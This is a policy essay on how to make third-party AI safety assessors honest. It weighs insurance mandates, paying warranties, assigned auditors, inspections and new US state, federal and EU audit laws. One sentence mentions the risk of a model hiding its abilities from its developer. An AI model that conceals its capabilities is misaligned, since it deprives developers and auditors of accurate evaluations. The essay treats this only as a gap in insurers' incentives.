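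Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm for which a court would hold it liable, so its expected claims are $5 million a year. An insurer that mistook it for a careful developer with a 1% chance might charge a little over $1 million a year, and would lose nearly $4 million a year on average. It would bear that loss even if nobody had read its assessment or shown it to be careless. The insurer would also monitor the developer throughout the policy, and could refuse to renew unless the developer fixed a problem.

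Weil's main precedent is the early history of Underwriters Laboratories. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who had to pay when badly wired buildings burned, and it earned its authority while accountable to them. Car insurance is a more recent example. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to other people, and the insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars drivers buy, so their position is closer to that of bystanders whom AI may harm.

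Insurers have no record of AI disasters from which to calculate a price, but Weil argues that they have often worked without such a record. They insured satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, before any reactor had melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and it can charge more for a developer whose systems are hard to evaluate. Developers would then save money by being easier to inspect. To keep up with AI progress, Weil proposes yearly policies that cover the whole company, with a fresh assessment after a large change such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights.

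AIG provides a more worrying precedent. Before 2008, the giant American insurer sold protection against losses on CDOs, the repackaged mortgage products that the rating agencies had misjudged. AIG had its own money at risk and still misjudged them, and in September 2008 the US government had to rescue it. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not sufficient for good verification. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG had set aside no capital to cover this protection, which it sold as derivatives that insurance regulators did not supervise. Weil's plan would prevent that failure by having regulators check that insurers hold enough capital. But an insurer whose staff earn yearly bonuses for selling policies can still be slow to admit that the policies are underpriced.

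Weil points out the most important limit of his proposal, which is that an insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses beyond the most it can be made to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and the policy pays up to $500 million. A precaution that halved the chance would cut the public's expected losses by $50 million a year but the insurer's by only $250,000. For such risks, he writes, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

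He also suggests ways to increase the money at stake for the largest harms. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage when any one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at another company's reactor. The government could share the cost, as it does for terrorism insurance. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer almost caused.

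Weil argues that insurers would reduce catastrophic risk anyway, because containment, monitoring and security against theft prevent small disasters as well as large ones. This is plausible for those precautions, but less so for tests of dangers that would produce no ordinary insurance claims, such as a model hiding its abilities from its developer.

A government could try the idea without a mandate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require frontier companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

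### Certificates that pay out

An assessor could also back its certificate with money, for example by promising to pay a customer $1 million if the certified agent leaked the customer's data within a year. The promise would cost the assessor an average of $10,000 for a well-built agent with a 1% chance of a leak, and $200,000 for a badly built one with a 20% chance. If the assessor charged $100,000 for the certificate, it would make money on the first agent and lose money on the second. The promise distinguishes good agents from bad ones, as schooling distinguishes workers in Spence's model, because it costs far more when the certificate is wrong.

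AIUC comes closest to this, since it sells insurance on the agents it certifies. But liability insurance protects the vendor, and pays other people only once they have a valid claim against the vendor. The bank in the earlier example, which lost $6 million when its certified agent leaked account details, would first have to win or settle a claim against the software company. Even then, a policy with a $5 million limit would not cover the full loss. A warranty that paid the bank directly, without proof of carelessness, would be worth more to it. So a customer choosing a certified agent should ask to see the policy as well as the report, and check whose losses the policy covers, its limit and its exclusions.

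It also matters whose money is at risk. Insurance start-ups commonly sell policies backed by a larger insurer. If the larger insurer bears all the losses, the start-up risks its commission and its relationship with that insurer. This gives it some incentive to certify carefully, but much less than if it had to pay the claims itself.

Insurers already sell cover for some AI failures. Weil reports that Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. These failures are frequent and inexpensive enough for an insurer to learn from its claims. A payout would add much less credibility to a certificate about a rare disaster, or about harm to bystanders that the policy excluded. For those risks, the certifier is in the same position as an ordinary firm paid by the vendor.

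### Who chooses and pays

Another approach is to reduce what assessors gain from a lenient verdict, rather than increase what they lose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and developers to disclose their financial relationships, and recommend standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for staff who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. They call for "urgently" exploring other ways to pay auditors, but don't settle on one. Many of the paper's authors work for assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have an interest in more auditing, but these recommendations would restrict their own organisations.

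One alternative is the system that worked in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and engineers rechecked some of their readings. Illinois's new AI safety law already makes the largest developers share the state's cost of administering it, and a legislature could use a similar levy to pay auditors assigned by the state.

Guaranteed work might make assessors careless, as opponents of the Senate's 2010 plan for rating agencies argued. A partial answer is to assign more work to assessors whose earlier findings held up when rechecked, much as researchers in Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. Developers can also fairly object that an assigned assessor would see their most sensitive secrets. The rules could let a developer reject an assessor for poor security or for links to a competitor, but not for an earlier harsh report.

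Regulators could also limit an assessor's dependence on any one client. Under a 10% limit like the one for American rating agencies, an AI assessor with clients of equal size would need at least eleven. A firm that certifies customer-service agents could easily find that many. One that worked only for developers of the most advanced models might not, so a 10% rule would force it to take on other work or find other funding. Grants and public money could fill the gap, though the assessor could come to depend on a large donor instead.

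### Licences and inspections

After the accounting fraud at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect the auditors of US public companies. Firms that audit more than 100 of those companies face an inspection every year. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing them. Langenbucher notes that the Act also stopped auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audit.

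Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good the audits are.

Weil's objection that a government able to second-guess the verifiers would hardly need them is serious. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related point when it opposed a state registry of AI auditors. Its representative said that a registry without clear standards would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal, which reports on public hearings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of this complaint, since it describes effective assessment of AI systems as an open technical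 and policy challenge.

But an inspector can catch a lot without knowing whether a model is safe. It can check whether the assessor ran the tests it reported, kept the records, had the access it claimed and did not help build the system. The New York comptroller's review of hiring audits showed how much an inspector can find in published reports alone. Inspectors would be much less able to overrule a judgement such as "the safeguards are adequate", and Weil's objection still has force there.

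An assessor loses business because of inspections only if the reports name it, and the SEC's reports on rating agencies do not name the agencies. The PCAOB publishes reports on named firms, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to make the fixes but leaves clients and investors uninformed in the meantime.

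Langenbucher prefers rules on transparency and governance to strict liability. She would require assessors to publish their testing standards and methods in general terms, and to issue a short certificate or score for each client explaining what they tested. The details of how a client met the requirements would stay confidential. Publishing methods would let rivals copy them and might lock in standards too early, but she thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks when outsiders may never be able to tell that an assessor has failed. Rivals who can read an assessor's methods can also point out if its tests are too easy.

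Her governance rules would require assessors to be accredited and independent, and would give them someone at the client to report to besides the managers whose work they judge. Financial auditors report to the audit committee of a company's board. Few companies have a board committee for AI, though Meta, Citigroup and Lockheed Martin have given existing committees some responsibility for it. Such a committee might protect an assessor from losing the contract after a harsh report, because the criticized managers would not decide alone whether to renew it.

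### The proposals in the honesty condition

The table uses illustrative figures to apply the proposals to the established firm and the start-up from the earlier example, both of which can gain $2 million from a false pass. Under assignment, an assessor gains nothing by pleasing a client, so the only gain left is the $500,000 it saves by testing less. The inspections catch one false pass in ten, and the inspector publishes the result. This raises the chance of exposure from 5% to 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), because a false pass now stays hidden only if both the inspectors and everyone else miss it.

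| Change | Term it alters | Established firm: gain and expected cost | Start-up: gain and expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None; damages capped at the $1m fee | None | $2m and $1.05m: lenient | $2m and $0.25m: lenient |
| Liability up to $45m that no contract can waive, with an award after half of exposures | Damages | $2m and $2.13m: honest | $2m and $0.25m: lenient |
| Assigned assessor, paid from a central fund | Gain | $0.5m and $1.05m: honest | $0.5m and $0.25m: lenient |
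| Published inspections | Chance of exposure | $2m and $3.05m: honest | $2m and $0.73m: lenient |
| Assignment and published inspections | Gain and chance of exposure | $0.5m and $3.05m: honest | $0.5m and $0.73m: honest |

Any one of the changes is enough to make the established firm honest, although liability only barely does so. The start-up becomes honest only when assignment and inspections are combined. Many AI assessors are more like the start-up, so a law that only voided disclaimers would not be enough to make them honest.

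Assignment can also backfire. If the authority keeps sending work to an assessor regardless of its record, the assessor loses less future business when its poor testing is exposed. If the established firm would lose only $5 million instead of $20 million, its expected loss falls to $0.3 million, less than the $0.5 million it saves by skimping on tests.

The table leaves out insurance because an insurer's risk depends on the chance of a successful claim, rather than the chance that someone exposes a bad assessment. An insurer that has cleared a dangerous developer pays when the harm happens. A warranty works the same way, up to its limit. Both depend on the harm being visible, traceable to the AI system and small enough to pay for.

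Requiring assessors to carry liability insurance gives victims someone who can pay, which matters most when the assessor is small. But insurance may also reduce the assessor's own loss, as TÜV Rheinland's did when the firm set money aside for court proceedings. The insurer then has to give the assessor a reason to be careful, by raising the premium or leaving the assessor to pay part of each claim.

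### What the new laws require

California enacted SB 813 without the proposed liability shield for certified developers. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the legislature passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives developers no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit could therefore help a developer persuade a court that it had been careful. This is a much weaker version of Partnoy's regulatory licence, but it still gives developers a reason to want an audit other than its findings.

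SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

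The law also became narrower on its way through the legislature. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The signed law creates no commission and covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering or conducting such an audit without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor may not audit a system it materially helped to design or operate, or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An ordinary fee does not count as such an interest. The auditor's staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and people who held a relevant job at the client in the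 past 12 months may not work on it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

AB 1405 also requires informative disclaimers. Every report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access or evidence. The auditor must also sign a statement that it followed the law's requirements. This is a factual claim about the auditor's own work, so the auditor could not easily defend a false statement by calling it an opinion. However, the auditor owes the report only to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

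An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the state attorney general. Losing registration adds the loss of some future business to the honesty condition. That loss may be small at first, because few California laws yet require an AI audit. MLex (2026) reported that analysts expect more rules, and quoted one, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

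Illinois went further by making audits compulsory, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither required them to hire an independent auditor. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state House by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

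From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual outside audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must hire the auditor and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether selling consulting services to the developer would disqualify an auditor.

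The auditor must describe its methods, its conflicts of interest and any material deviation from the law, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and describe the redactions as far as it safely can. The developer therefore can't withhold a bad report entirely, as it could under some older testing agreements, but it can still hire a different auditor the following year.

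The audit checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, mainly that it publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer writes that plan and chooses its own thresholds, so it could pass with an undemanding plan. Passing the audit therefore doesn't show that the developer's models are safe.

All the Act's penalties fall on developers. A large developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The Act's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only developers. An auditor that signs a false report risks its reputation and whatever liability it has under ordinary law, which the Act does not change. Publishing the report may even help the auditor if a reader sues, since American courts have given the most protection to opinions addressed to the general public.

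The EU's AI Act is stricter about independence. According to Langenbucher, notified bodies must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not sell consulting that would conflict with their judgement. But these rules do not cover the consultancies that help developers assess themselves, and developers may choose self-assessment for most systems.

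Article 31(9) of the Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance but sets no minimum amount. The requirement does not apply if the member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself, and it probably does not help injured third parties.

| Law | Who must be assessed | What independence means | What a careless assessor risks under the law | Does passing shield the developer? |
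| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | No control by the client; fee may not depend on the result | Suspension or loss of its designation | No, but a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, though auditors must register | No impairing interest; no auditing of its own work | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No financial interest on either side; fee may not depend on the result | No specific penalty | No |
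| EU AI Act | Some biometric systems | No ties to the developer or its competitors; no conflicting consulting | Loss of its authorisation; liability under national law | No |

All four laws let the developer pay the assessor, and none voids a disclaimer or a liability cap. An IVO in California could lose its designation for a misleading report and still owe the client no more than its fee, if its contract capped liability at that amount.

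Connecticut's law, enacted in spring 2026, gives developers more in return for a certificate. Weil reports that it sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without protecting it completely. With so few firms, the department could watch each one closely. But developers would have reason to pay for a certificate that helps them win lawsuits even if nobody believed it, so the department would have to be willing to remove a lenient firm.

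The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not define independence, so a developer could comply by hiring a firm that had helped build the safeguards under review. California would not allow this for the audits it regulates.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, is more demanding. Weil says it would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Developers would still typically choose and pay their IVOs. Since the bill already provides for licences and federal supervision, Weil would amend it to tie verification to compulsory insurance. If it became law, the bill could also replace part of the Illinois system, which lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal law instead if that law's audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter.
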